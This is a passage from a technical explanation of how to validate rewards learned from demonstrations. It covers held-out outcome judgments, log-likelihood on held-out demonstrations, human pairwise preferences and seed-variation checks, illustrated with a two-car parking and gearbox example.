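People can often judge the outcome on the real machine, such as whether a car is parked in the bay, even if they can't write the reward. The outcomes must not be used in training, and there must be enough attempts. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 20 attempts will usually fall between about 30 and 70 per cent.

A stronger test uses a few demonstrations that the reward learning never used, recorded in the learner's environment or a similar one. The engineer plans with the learned reward under those dynamics and checks how well the resulting policy predicts the person's choices. In the parking example, suppose a driver who is used to the other gearbox pushes the lever down 95 times in 100. The policy planned from the learned reward gives the same probabilities, so its average log-likelihood is −0.20 per choice. Guessing scores −0.69, and a policy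 cloned from demonstrations in the first car, where the lever usually goes up, scores −2.85. A reward whose policy predicts no better than guessing fails the test, even if it scored well in joint training.

If nobody can demonstrate in the learner's environment, people can compare recordings of the learner. The engineer shows them pairs of episodes without the scores and counts how often they prefer the episode with the higher learned reward. With 100 independent pairs, chance agreement has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so agreement above 60 per cent is unlikely to be luck. The pairs should include some episodes from fresh policies, because episodes from the end of joint training may all look much the same.

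Learning the reward several times, from different random seeds or different halves of the demonstrations, takes even less effort. If policies trained on the resulting rewards behave differently, the data don't determine the reward well enough for this learner. Agreement proves much less, because the rewards can all be wrong in the same way. Ten state-action rewards learned from recordings of the first car would probably all favour pushing the lever up, and all ten policies would back the second car into the street.
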